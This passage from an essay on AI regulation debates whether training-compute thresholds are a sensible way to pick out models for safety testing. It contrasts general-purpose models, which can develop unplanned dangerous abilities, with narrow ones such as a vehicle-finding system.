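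Khlaaf and colleagues object to the thresholds even for language models, because developers have matched large models with far less computing. It is still reasonable to defend the thresholds, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test. Very large training runs are also fairly hard to hide because they need expensive data centres, and a high limit spares universities and small companies. The thresholds only have to select models for closer testing, so even a crude measure of danger can be useful.

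That defence depends on the kind of model. Shevlane and colleagues worry about general-purpose models partly because these models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers never sought, and more training makes this more likely. The developers of a vehicle finder chose its ability and labelled thousands of examples to train it. A regulator can know without counting operations that the model finds vehicles, but still needs to find out who is buying it.
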